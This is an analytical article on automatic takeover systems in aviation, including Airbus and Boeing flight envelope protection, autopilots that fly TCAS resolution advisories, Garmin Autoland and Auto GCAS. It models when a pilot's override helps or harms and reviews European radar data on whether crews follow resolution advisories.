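*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports tests of such a system on a light aircraft with an ordinary commercial autopilot. The system avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software. Automatic ground collision avoidance can work outside fighters, but the F-16's record does not show how reliable a civil version would be.

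### Flight envelope protection

Auto GCAS takes the controls for a few seconds. Flight envelope protection leaves the pilot flying but limits or resists dangerous commands.

On the Airbus A320, the computers apply hard limits during normal operation:

- **Bank:** The aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees. If the pilot releases the stick at more than 33 degrees, it rolls back to 33.
- **Pitch:** The nose will not rise more than 30 degrees above the horizon or drop more than 15 degrees below it. The upper limit is lower at low speed.
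- **Load:** With the flaps up, the pilot can pull no more than 2.5g and push no further than minus 1g.
- **Angle of attack:** As the wing approaches a stall, the stick begins to command angle of attack directly. Pulling it all the way back gives the highest angle the computers allow, which is still below the stall. The engines can also go to full thrust automatically.
- **Speed:** If the aircraft flies too fast, the computers raise the nose.

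The bank and load limits are closely related because the load in a level turn, in g, is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 67 degrees that is about 2.6g, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back against the pilot. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 30 degrees or less. As the aircraft slows towards a stall, the autothrottle can add power, and the pilot has to pull the control column harder and cannot trim the force away. But a pilot who keeps pushing or pulling can go beyond each limit, and a cockpit switch disconnects the computers that provide the protection.

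Airbus argues that hard limits help pilots get maximum performance from the aircraft in an emergency. A crew trying to avoid a hillside can immediately pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Without this protection, they have to find the edge of the stall themselves, under extreme stress, and hold the aircraft there.

Boeing believes the pilot should have final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times its limit load before it fails, so an airliner with a limit of 2.5g has to withstand 3.75g. A pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably exceed the limit and risk bending the aircraft.

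A 1985 accident illustrates both arguments. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled about 5g as they recovered, damaging the aircraft, but landed it in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5g would have prevented that pull, but a hard limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling into the dive.

Hard limits also had mixed effects in 2009, when a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the limits let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But just before the aircraft hit the water, the software reduced its response to the captain's nose-up commands.

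Hard and soft limits both depend on sensors. When the computers lose reliable data, Airbus aircraft drop some of the protections, which is how the crew of Air France flight 447 were able to stall their aircraft. Bad data that the computers fail to reject can be worse, because it can trigger a protection when there is no danger, as on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. A soft limit gives the pilot a direct way to resist such an error, which is a good reason to prefer it where sensor faults are a serious concern. Hard limits are better at preventing a panicked pilot from stalling a working aircraft.

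### Autopilots that fly a resolution advisory

On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly an RA that the pilot would otherwise fly by hand.

Paule Botargues, an Airbus engineer, wrote in HindSight (2008), a magazine from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, that some crews responded to resolution advisories (instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision) late, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Botargues put this down to surprise and stress, made worse by an unfamiliar procedure. Pilots had to disconnect the autopilot, turn off the flight director (the bars that show where to point the nose) and fly to a target on the vertical speed display. Overreactions could injure people in the cabin or take the aircraft past the altitude a controller had assigned.

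The newer system works like this:

1. A traffic advisory arms the mode.
2. If an RA follows and the current vertical speed is unsafe, the autopilot changes it. It aims for a speed 200 feet per minute inside the safe range, so that the aircraft moves no further from its assigned path than necessary. It does not change the aircraft's heading.
3. If the current vertical speed is already safe, the autopilot holds it and remains ready in case the RA changes.
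4. When the danger has passed, the autopilot heads back towards the selected altitude at about 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot then chooses how to continue.

If the autopilot is off when the RA begins, it stays off, and the flight director bars appear to show the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The machine therefore moves the controls only when the crew have already engaged the autopilot, which makes this the mildest form of automatic takeover discussed here. The crew can also disconnect the autopilot and return to the standard procedure at any time.

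Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories, based on an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, and it shows that pilots rarely reject the function when they have a free choice. But leaving the autopilot on is also the easiest thing to do, and the figure does not show whether the aircraft ended up further apart.

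An Airbus function called TCAP also prevents some of the unneeded RAs that planned level-offs cause. If a traffic advisory sounds as an aircraft nears its selected altitude, TCAP automatically makes the aircraft level off more gently. This often removes the need for an RA, without any action by the crew.

Every A350 and A380 can fly a resolution advisory (RA) on autopilot, and Airbus has installed the function by default on new A330s since 2012 and new A320-family aircraft since 2017. But when Airbus checked, only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had it switched on. Some of the others already had the necessary equipment, so their airlines only had to activate the function.

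### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland can land an aircraft without help from anyone on board. The American avionics company Garmin designed it mainly for small aircraft whose only pilot becomes incapacitated. Regulators first certified it in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

Passengers or pilots can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if it detects that the pilot has stopped using the controls. In Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, the sequence on a Pilatus single-engine turboprop runs as follows:

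1. The system checks the weather, the aircraft's condition and its navigation data, then picks an airport and plans a route.
2. It flies the route, taking account of terrain and fuel, and contacts air traffic control.
3. It lands, brings the aircraft to a stop and shuts down the engine.

A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. If nobody does, Autoland keeps control until the aircraft is on the ground with its engine off.

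Autoland has had one recorded real-world activation. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 operated by Buffalo River Aviation left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically when the air in the cabin became too thin.

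Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and flew there. A synthetic voice told controllers of a "pilot incapacitation" and said the aircraft would land on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes, King Air Magazine reports. The operator also said that the pilots had lost communication with air traffic control, according to General Aviation News' *King Air lands itself at KBJC* (2025). The aircraft landed safely, and neither pilot was hurt.

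The radio message was wrong, because neither pilot was incapacitated. Buffalo River said the pilots had deliberately left the system in control, a decision that AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* describes as a "conservative judgment". They could have taken back control with the disconnect button.

The flight shows that Autoland can choose an airport, fly to it and land after a real failure. It does not show that Autoland saved anyone's life, since two conscious pilots with oxygen could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. The flight also exposed a flaw in the system, which reported an incapacitated crew because it had activated, although it could not tell what condition the pilots were in. Controllers who believe that no pilot is flying will sensibly clear other traffic out of the way, but they may also stop expecting the crew to answer or change course.

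### Does automatic takeover remove the pilot's authority?

The pilots' main objection to automatic takeover is that it removes their final authority. How far it does so varies from system to system:

| System | How the pilot can stop it | When the pilot gets full control back |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Use the override | When the aircraft is clear of the ground |
| Airbus hard limits | Turn off flight control computers | Only after turning off the protection |
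| Boeing soft limits | Push or pull harder | Never loses it |
| Autopilot flying an RA | Disconnect the autopilot | On disconnecting; otherwise the autopilot keeps flying |
| Garmin Autoland | Press the autopilot disconnect button | On disconnecting, or after landing |

The objection is strongest against Airbus's hard limits, because a pilot in an emergency may not have time to turn off the computers. It is much weaker against the other systems, because the pilot can override them and still benefit from them when unable to act.

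An override's usefulness depends on how long the pilot has to use it. The King Air crew had many minutes to watch Autoland and decide whether to trust it. An F-16 pilot has less than a second before Auto GCAS acts, which is too little time to judge whether a recovery is needed. The pilot can still use the override to stop an unnecessary pull-up after it begins. But in a genuine emergency, the pilot has in effect decided before take-off to let the system act, by leaving it on.

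Easy overrides also carry a risk, as Skoog's tests showed. Some of the pilots who most need Auto GCAS have lost track of which way is up, and they may fight a correct recovery. Designers can reduce this risk by letting a pilot pull harder at any time but requiring a separate, deliberate action to cancel the recovery. This would preserve the pilot's authority without letting a confused stick movement cancel the recovery.

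### What a count of saves leaves out

The F-16 saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS can prevent crashes. Deciding whether a takeover system makes flying safer overall also requires a count of the times it acted when it should not have:

net aircraft saved = aircraft saved − (unwanted activations × chance that each one causes a crash)

Suppose a system saves 12 aircraft but also activates unnecessarily 1,000 times. If 1 in 1,000 of those unnecessary activations causes a crash, the system destroys about one aircraft and is clearly worth having. If 1 in 50 does, the system still saves 12 aircraft but destroys about 20, so it does more harm than good.

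The second outcome is unlikely for the F-16, because the Air Force investigates its crashes and would probably have noticed a system that was destroying aircraft. Near misses are easier to overlook. An unwanted pull-up might bring one fighter close to another or interrupt an attack. The totals from Lockheed Martin and AFRL do not include such events.

LeClair and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation, and the distinction would be useful in any such count. A nuisance activation interferes with the flight but leaves it safe even if the pilot does nothing, while an unsafe activation creates a new danger. Nuisance activations still matter, because pilots who experience too many may switch the system off.

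Flight tests provide some reassurance. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, an engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor, yet the system never activated unnecessarily. But 141 hours is too short to reliably reveal a fairly rare problem. If the system activated unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours on average, the tests would have had only about a 13% chance of revealing it. Lockheed Martin has reported that more than 600 F-16s have the system. If each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would have about 120 unnecessary activations annually at that rate.

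Counts of saves also leave out the times when the system should have acted but failed. There is better evidence on this for the F-16. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the aircraft had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years after the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. If the system has faced 12 such emergencies and prevented a crash in all of them, its true success rate is probably at least 78%, since a less reliable system would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. The record is consistent with that estimate, but 12 cases are too few to establish a rate that high.

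By the same calculation, one successful Autoland activation proves little, because even a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Autoland's certification flights are stronger evidence. The missing figure for Auto GCAS, the number of unwanted activations, should be easier to obtain because Skoog's design includes a function for recording activations. The Air Force could publish that number alongside the number of saves.

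## The case that the pilot's override becomes the riskier choice

Auto GCAS, Garmin Autoland and the autopilots that fly RAs all let the pilot cancel what the machine is doing. An override can look like free insurance, because a pilot who never needs it seems to lose nothing by having it. But pilots can also override a machine that is right, and those mistakes matter more as the machine improves. The argument runs as follows:

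1. An override prevents a crash only when the machine is wrong and the pilot is right. When the machine is right, an override can cause a crash.
2. As engineers improve the machine, pilots have fewer of its errors to correct.
3. Wrongful overrides do not become rarer at the same rate, because they come from the pilot's own confusion, surprise or distrust.
4. Pilots who hardly ever see the machine fail may also get worse at noticing when it does.
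5. Beyond some level of reliability, overrides therefore cause more crashes than they prevent.

Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in July 2002 after TCAS instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb, and both descended. TCAS was only advisory, but a pilot who overrode an autopilot flying the same climb would have created the same danger.

### Researchers who questioned the pilot's final authority

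Human-factors researchers began making parts of this argument in the 1990s. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), Inagaki calculated how different ways of dividing responsibility would perform when people distrust a warning system or misread the situation, and concluded that it is "not wise to stick to" the principle that a human must always be in control. Inagaki repeated the conclusion for aviation in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005). But Inagaki wants authority to move back and forth with the situation rather than pass permanently to the machine. For example, an analysis of take-off divides authority by speed.

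Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, come closest to a mathematical case against the override. Their examples are from driving. In one, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind, and the car's computer can respond in three ways. It can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder, or ignore the driver's steering for a moment. The last two correspond to the soft and hard limits on airliners. The chance of preventing the accident is:

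- **Hard limit:** chance of detecting the lane change × chance of recognising the danger
- **Soft limit or warning:** the same product × chance that the driver gives up the lane change

The hard limit always prevents at least as many accidents as the warning, because it does not depend on the driver. Suppose the computer gets each of its two judgments right 95% of the time, and 80% of drivers heed a warning. The hard limit would then prevent about 90% of the accidents, and the warning about 72%.

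All three designs intervene by mistake equally often, but an unnecessary warning annoys the driver, an unnecessary soft limit makes the driver push harder, and an unnecessary hard limit blocks a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan do not estimate how much harm these mistakes do, so they show that hard limits are best at preventing the accidents they are designed to prevent, but not that they do the least harm overall.

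Inagaki and Sheridan also report simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they were reluctant to let the computer block a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. One of their remedies is to let the driver override the computer.

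Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) compares a person and a machine by how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious each mistake is and how common failures are. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a study of such errors, which found that automation may be better at handling time-critical failures, while people should handle most others. That supports automatic takeover in a few emergencies more than giving the machine ever more authority.

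### A model of when an override helps

A simple model makes the argument precise. Its numbers are invented for illustration. It covers only emergencies in which the right response saves the aircraft and the wrong one destroys it, and it uses three probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the machine is wrong.
- *r* is the chance that the pilot corrects the machine when it is wrong.
- *w* is the chance that the pilot wrongly overrides the machine when it is right.

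The chance of losing the aircraft is then:

loss without an override = m

loss with an override = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)w

The first term of the second formula covers machine errors that the pilot fails to correct, and the second covers wrongful overrides. The benefit of having an override is the first formula's loss minus the second's, or mr − (1 − m)w. This is positive only when m is greater than w ÷ (r + w).

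Suppose pilots correct half of the machine's errors (r = 0.5) and wrongly override it 1% of the time (w = 0.01). The crossover is at m = 0.02, so the override helps only if the machine is wrong in more than about 1 emergency in 50. If complacency lowers r to 0.2, the crossover comes sooner in the machine's development, when it is still wrong in about 1 emergency in 21 (m = 0.048).

| Chance that the machine is wrong (m) | Loss without an override | Loss with an alert pilot (r = 0.5) | Loss with a complacent pilot (r = 0.2) |
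|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.0108 |

At m = 0.1, the override prevents about four losses in every 100 emergencies. At m = 0.001, it makes a loss about ten times as likely. Even if the machine were perfect, pilots would lose 1 aircraft in 100 emergencies by overriding it. At m = 0.03, the override reduces losses if the pilot is alert but increases them if the pilot is complacent.

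The model supports the argument only if real pilots and machines have values like these.

### Removing the override and removing the pilot

Some developers of autonomous aircraft make the stronger claim that pilots should leave the cockpit. This is a separate question, because a pilot on board may have no override and a person on the ground may have one:

| | Someone can overrule the machine | Nobody can overrule it |
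|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | An autopilot with a disconnect switch | An armed autofeather system |
| No pilot on board | Wisk's planned air taxi | Thomas Yarsley's proposed autonomous aircraft |

Wisk, a Boeing-backed company, is developing a pilotless air taxi. Its head of autonomy, Lovgren, argues in *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation* that automation will make flying safer, since 80% of accidents in general aviation (mostly private and light-aircraft flying) are attributed to human error. Lovgren also gives commercial reasons for removing pilots, who can account for half the cost of an on-demand flight and take up a seat.

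The 80% figure combines wrongful overrides with every other human mistake, such as running out of fuel, and leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. It therefore does not show that overrides are dangerous or provide an estimate of m, r or w.

Wisk's aircraft would also keep a form of override. According to Wisk's *Autonomy, explained*, a supervisor on the ground will monitor every flight and can send the aircraft a new command at any time. The model still applies, but r might be lower because the supervisor may be watching several aircraft through a data link. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong warns in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that someone can be formally responsible for a flight without having the time, information or technical means to control its outcome.

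Yarsley, a flight instructor, goes further, arguing in Air Facts Journal that a truly autonomous aircraft would have no cockpit, no remote pilot and no "I've got it" button. Every aircraft would use the same rule-based software, without machine learning, so that it behaved predictably. But predictable software can repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed.

People may also want full autonomy for reasons unrelated to wrongful overrides. In an article on flying taxis, Airbus (2019) noted that designing for full autonomy from the start avoids building controls for a temporary fallback pilot, although it makes certification and public acceptance harder. ALPA, the pilots' union, which has its own interest in the outcome, argued in Fortune (2024) that the push for fewer pilots is about profit. Wisk's own reasons include cost, but a company's motives do not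 determine whether its aircraft are safer.

### Reliability in emergencies

A machine can be extremely reliable on ordinary flights but unreliable in emergencies. Suppose an emergency occurs on 1 flight in 100,000, and the machine gets 20% of emergencies wrong but makes no other mistakes. It would be right on 99.9998% of flights. But m, its error rate in emergencies, would be 0.2. With an alert pilot, the override would cut losses from 0.2 to 0.108.

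Emergencies can degrade the data that automation relies on. In 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380. Debris cut hundreds of cables, and the automation received nonsensical sensor readings. Communications of the ACM reports that some of the automation's advice was dangerous, such as moving fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored this advice and landed safely. If the automation had transferred the fuel itself and the crew had been unable to stop it, the damage might have become much harder to survive.

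Some systems disconnect in an emergency instead of making a wrong decision. On AirAsia flight 8501, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its flight envelope protection. The pilot flying was startled and stalled the aircraft, according to OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations. This was not a wrongful override, because the autopilot had already disconnected. The crash still shows that comparing pilots with working automation is misleading if the automation stops working in the hardest cases.

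Supporters of machine authority can reply that developers should measure m in emergencies and improve it there. They could also propose giving the machine authority only over hazards it handles well, such as an imminent collision with the ground. But in proposing this, they concede that general reliability is not enough. The proposal also doesn't cover emergencies that nobody planned for, which Inagaki gives as the main reason for keeping people in such systems.

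Sheridan (2014, *Automation as alien*) thinks automation should take control when a person would have to act within a well-defined window of time, but questions whether designers can define such situations well. Sheridan reads the research as favouring something between full automation and full human control.

### Reducing wrongful overrides

Designers could keep the override and try to make wrongful overrides rarer. Inagaki recommends displays that help people see what the automation is going to do, why, and what its limits are. A pilot who can see that the aircraft is climbing to avoid traffic has less reason to push the nose down. Training could also help.

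In the model, if m is 0.001 and r is 0.5, the override helps only if w is below about 0.0005, or 1 wrongful override in 2,000 emergencies. That is one-twentieth of the illustrative value of 1 in 100. Displays and training might achieve this rate when an emergency develops over several minutes, but that seems much less likely when a startled pilot has only a few seconds.

Reducing w can also reduce r. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of autonomous systems, notes that people rarely intervene when they trust a system too much and intervene too often when they distrust it. Teaching pilots to trust the machine might therefore prevent wrongful overrides but make them slower to correct real errors, while teaching them to be suspicious could do the opposite. If training raised r from 0.5 to 0.6 but also raised w from 0.01 to 0.02, the crossover would rise from about 0.02 to 0.032. The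 override would stop being useful sooner, even though pilots caught more errors.

A Flight International editorial on FlightGlobal's website argued that captains readily correct a first officer's mistake but hesitate to correct a computer's. It proposed better training so that captains treat the computer as another subordinate. This would work only if captains also learned when the computer was right.

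Better design can sometimes help pilots correct the automation's errors without making them more likely to override it when it is right. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. Boeing left the 737 MAX's nose-down software out of the pilots' manual and did not train them to override it. Telling pilots about the software would have made its errors easier to correct without giving them a new reason to distrust it when it was working.

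The pilot's role before the emergency also matters. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* tells designers to ask which failures pilots detect better while flying, which they detect better while monitoring, and how long they need to "warm up" when they take over. But keeping a person at the controls does not guarantee attention. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, described measuring people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator in the Physics Today interview *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026). Their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even when they were driving themselves.

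### Faults that mislead both pilot and machine

Pilots can correct a machine only if they can tell that it is wrong. If a faulty sensor feeds both the computer and the pilot's display, the display may show the same false airspeed or angle of attack that the computer is using.

The model accounts for this because r is the fraction of the machine's errors that pilots correct. Suppose half of those errors come from a sensor that also misleads the pilot, and half come from software faults. If pilots correct 20% of the sensor errors and 80% of the software errors, r is 0.5. Someone who measured r using only software faults would get 0.8 and overestimate the value of the override.

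Shared faults therefore weaken the case for the pilot as a backup, but they are also a reason to give pilots independent information. The Flight International editorial points out that airliners carry standby instruments with their own sensors and power supply. These show little more than attitude, altitude, heading and speed, but that should be enough to keep the aircraft stable. Computers can also use independent sensors. If a computer compares their readings and rejects the faulty one, m falls. If it cannot tell which reading is wrong, a pilot who can look out of the window may still have an advantage.

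### Unequal mistakes and contested controls

In the basic model, every mistake is equally harmful. In reality, a wrongful override may only delay a manoeuvre, while an uncorrected machine error may cause the aircraft to hit the ground. The override can also be the more harmful mistake, because cancelling a necessary climb is far worse than flying an unnecessary one.

If *k* is the average harm of a wrongful override divided by the average harm of an uncorrected machine error, the crossover becomes:

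m = kw ÷ (r + kw)

With r = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the crossover is about 0.02 if the harms are equal. If wrongful overrides do only a tenth as much harm, the crossover falls to 0.002, so the override remains useful with a much better machine. If wrongful overrides do ten times as much harm, the crossover rises to about 0.17.

The model also assumes that an override transfers control cleanly, but pilot and machine can make opposing control inputs. Inagaki describes how an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the pilot accidentally selected a go-around, which tells the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down. The autopilot treated this as a disturbance and used the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose up. The aircraft stalled, although either landing or climbing alone might have been safe.

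Disconnecting the automation can also cause trouble. In 1985, an engine failed on a China Airlines 747. The autopilot was lowering the left wing to counter the resulting pull, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled over to the right and dived.

These accidents could support removing the override, because the pilot could then no longer work against the machine. They could also support a clearer override that first shows the pilot what the machine has been doing, then cancels its action completely. The second remedy would address what went wrong on both flights and still let the pilot correct errors. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, questions the assumption behind removing the override. According to Aerospace America, she argues that designers should stop treating automation as an independent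 actor that "grabs the controls" from a passive human, and should coordinate the two roles explicitly.

### Measuring rare errors

The lower the machine's error rate, m, the more emergencies engineers need to observe to confirm it. To be 95% confident that m is below the illustrative crossover of 0.02, they would need to see about 150 emergencies in a row without a machine error. Showing that m is below 0.001 would take about 3,000. Auto GCAS, by comparison, has about a dozen recorded saves.

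Certification targets do not show how often a system's decisions are right once an emergency has begun, because they cover its failures across all flying. A column in Aerospace America puts the acceptable failure rate at one in a billion for airliners and one in a million for single-engine aircraft. Regulators usually set such targets per flight hour.

Developers can create thousands of emergencies in a simulator. They can also run new software in the background on real flights and compare its choices with the pilots'. But simulators include only the emergencies that someone thought of, and most real flights don't have an emergency.

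Uncertainty about m favours keeping the override. In the model, the override's benefit rises in a straight line with m, so the choice depends on the probability-weighted average of m. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that m is 0.001 but see a 10% chance that it is 0.3. The average is about 0.031, which is above the crossover for an alert pilot, so the override is worth keeping even though the machine is probably good enough to do without it. But for a complacent pilot the crossover is 0.048, and the override does more harm than good. Knowing how well pilots supervise the machine can matter as much as knowing how reliable it is.

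The pilot's side of the model is easier to measure. Records of how crews respond to RAs can help estimate w, if researchers separate the RAs that pilots were right to reject from those they should have followed. Simulator experiments can estimate r by making the automation fail and counting how many pilots correct it in time. Accident reports alone give a poor estimate of r because, as one of Yarsley's readers pointed out, many of the accidents that pilots prevent go unrecorded.

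Measuring the three numbers separately would still not show how an override changes the pilot's behaviour. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a review of systems that adjust to an operator's condition, recommends controlled comparisons that record false alarms, failures to help when needed, and how well people override the system. Researchers could randomly assign airline crews to fly the same simulated emergencies with or without an override, and have the machine make mistakes in some of them.

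## Do pilots follow the warnings they get?

TCAS offers the best test of whether pilots follow warnings, because either a pilot or an autopilot can fly the same resolution advisory (RA). Aircraft also transmit their RAs to ground radar, so researchers can compare each RA with what the aircraft then did.

Most pilots get little practice with real RAs. A large European short-haul airline had about one for every 6,500 flight hours (EUROCONTROL, *TCAS RA not Followed*, 2017). At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

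### What European radar records show

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They examined 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, since a pilot may have no time to respond to a shorter one. They could not score 144 of these, which told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits.

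They scored the rest in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after 8 or 12 seconds. Method B checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as TCAS expects by then, given five seconds for the pilot to react and a vertical acceleration of 0.25g.

| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
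|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% (includes no response) | 17% (includes no response) | 31% | 28% |
| No response | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The first edition of the study, in October 2020, used only Method A. FlightGlobal reported its finding that crews had correctly followed 38% of RAs after eight seconds and flown in the opposite direction on 33%. Michalski and Drozdowski added Method B a few months later, after experts questioned whether pilots could physically respond as fast as Method A required.

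Pilots often could not comply quickly enough for Method A to count their response as correct. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA) to level off. The pilot reacts after five seconds, then levels off at 0.25g, which reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after the RA began, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A can therefore score the response as opposite, even though the pilot responded exactly as TCAS is designed to have pilots respond.

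Most of the alarming figure for opposite responses comes from level-off RAs, which account for 315 of the 348 that Method A found at eight seconds. Method B classes only one response to a level-off RA as opposite.

The 38% is therefore the share of aircraft that had reached the required vertical speed within eight seconds. The share of crews who tried to comply was much higher. Method B is a better guide to what the crews were doing. It suggests that about 90% had moved the aircraft in the right direction, although a third of these responses were too weak. The other 10% or so had done nothing or gone the wrong way. The radar data are also imprecise, because an RA can start up to four seconds before it first appears in the records.

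Crews responded poorly to climb and descend RAs under both methods, correctly following 21% to 34% of them, depending on the method and the time. Under Method B, after eight seconds, 27% of crews had not responded or had gone the wrong way, compared with 4% for level-off RAs. Airline crews did better than business-jet and military crews, but still failed to respond or went the wrong way in 18% of climb and descend RAs.

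A slow response to a level-off resolution advisory (RA) often does no harm, because the two aircraft are typically already due to level off 1,000 feet apart. One crew took more than 20 seconds to comply with such an RA and still passed the other aircraft with 952 feet of vertical separation.

More time did not help much with climb and descend RAs. After eight seconds, 35 crews had not responded to a climb RA. For 13 of them, the RA ended within the next four seconds. Of the other 22 crews, 20 had still not responded at 12 seconds and two had begun to move the wrong way. Crews in level flight responded worst. Of the 38 that received a climb or descend RA, 24 had not responded after eight seconds and only two were following it correctly.

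The consequences are harder to measure because few of the aircraft came very close. Among those that passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, vertical separation averaged 625 feet in the only two cases where crews followed a climb RA and 297 feet in the 17 where crews did not respond. In one of those 17, the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically.

A few crews would not have received an RA. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes above roughly 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. TCAS was not working on another 1.4% of flights. An autopilot that flies RAs could not have helped on these flights, because TCAS would not have issued any.

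### Why pilots decline an RA

Radar cannot record why pilots respond to a resolution advisory (RA) as they do, so EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed pilots online and received 3,800 responses. Of the 1,321 pilots who had received an RA in the previous five years and answered the question, 194 reported at least one that the crew could not follow or did not follow precisely. From the answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of RAs.

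That is close to the 10% of crews who, by Method B, did nothing or went the wrong way. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the pilots were volunteers describing their own lapses from memory, and a pilot who responded too weakly may not have known it.

The most common reasons were:

- The crew had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye (45%).
- The RA ended before they could respond (15%).
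- They were close to the ground (11%).
- They did not trust TCAS (5%).
- A controller had given a conflicting instruction (4%).

Some of these reasons are good. Stall, wind-shear and terrain warnings take priority over an RA, for example, and nobody can follow an RA that has already ended. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary of the results, about 38% of the refusals may have been legitimate. If so, crews had no recognised reason for failing to follow about 7% of all RAs.

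The 7% gives a rough idea of how often pilots wrongly reject a machine's decision, a rate assumed to be 1% for illustration in the model of overrides. But it should not go straight into that model, because the model covers only emergencies in which a wrong decision destroys the aircraft, whereas many RAs occur when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway. Ignoring an RA also takes no effort, while a pilot who rejects an automatic manoeuvre has to disconnect the autopilot.

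### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

Few pilots in the survey blamed a conflicting instruction from a controller, but such a conflict led to the worst accident of this kind. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev and a descend command to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

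The controller did not know about the RAs, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which order took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later clarified that crews must follow the RA. But the same mistake nearly caused another collision in June 2011. A Hahn Air business jet over Switzerland received a climb RA, and its crew then followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed a Germanwings A319 with 50 feet of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers at the company, so inexperience does not explain the error.

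Engineers have since improved how TCAS handles a crew that does not comply. An earlier version could fail to reverse its instructions if both aircraft were climbing or both were descending within 100 feet of each other. EUROCONTROL explains that Version 7.1 can reverse its instruction to the complying crew, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first resolution advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

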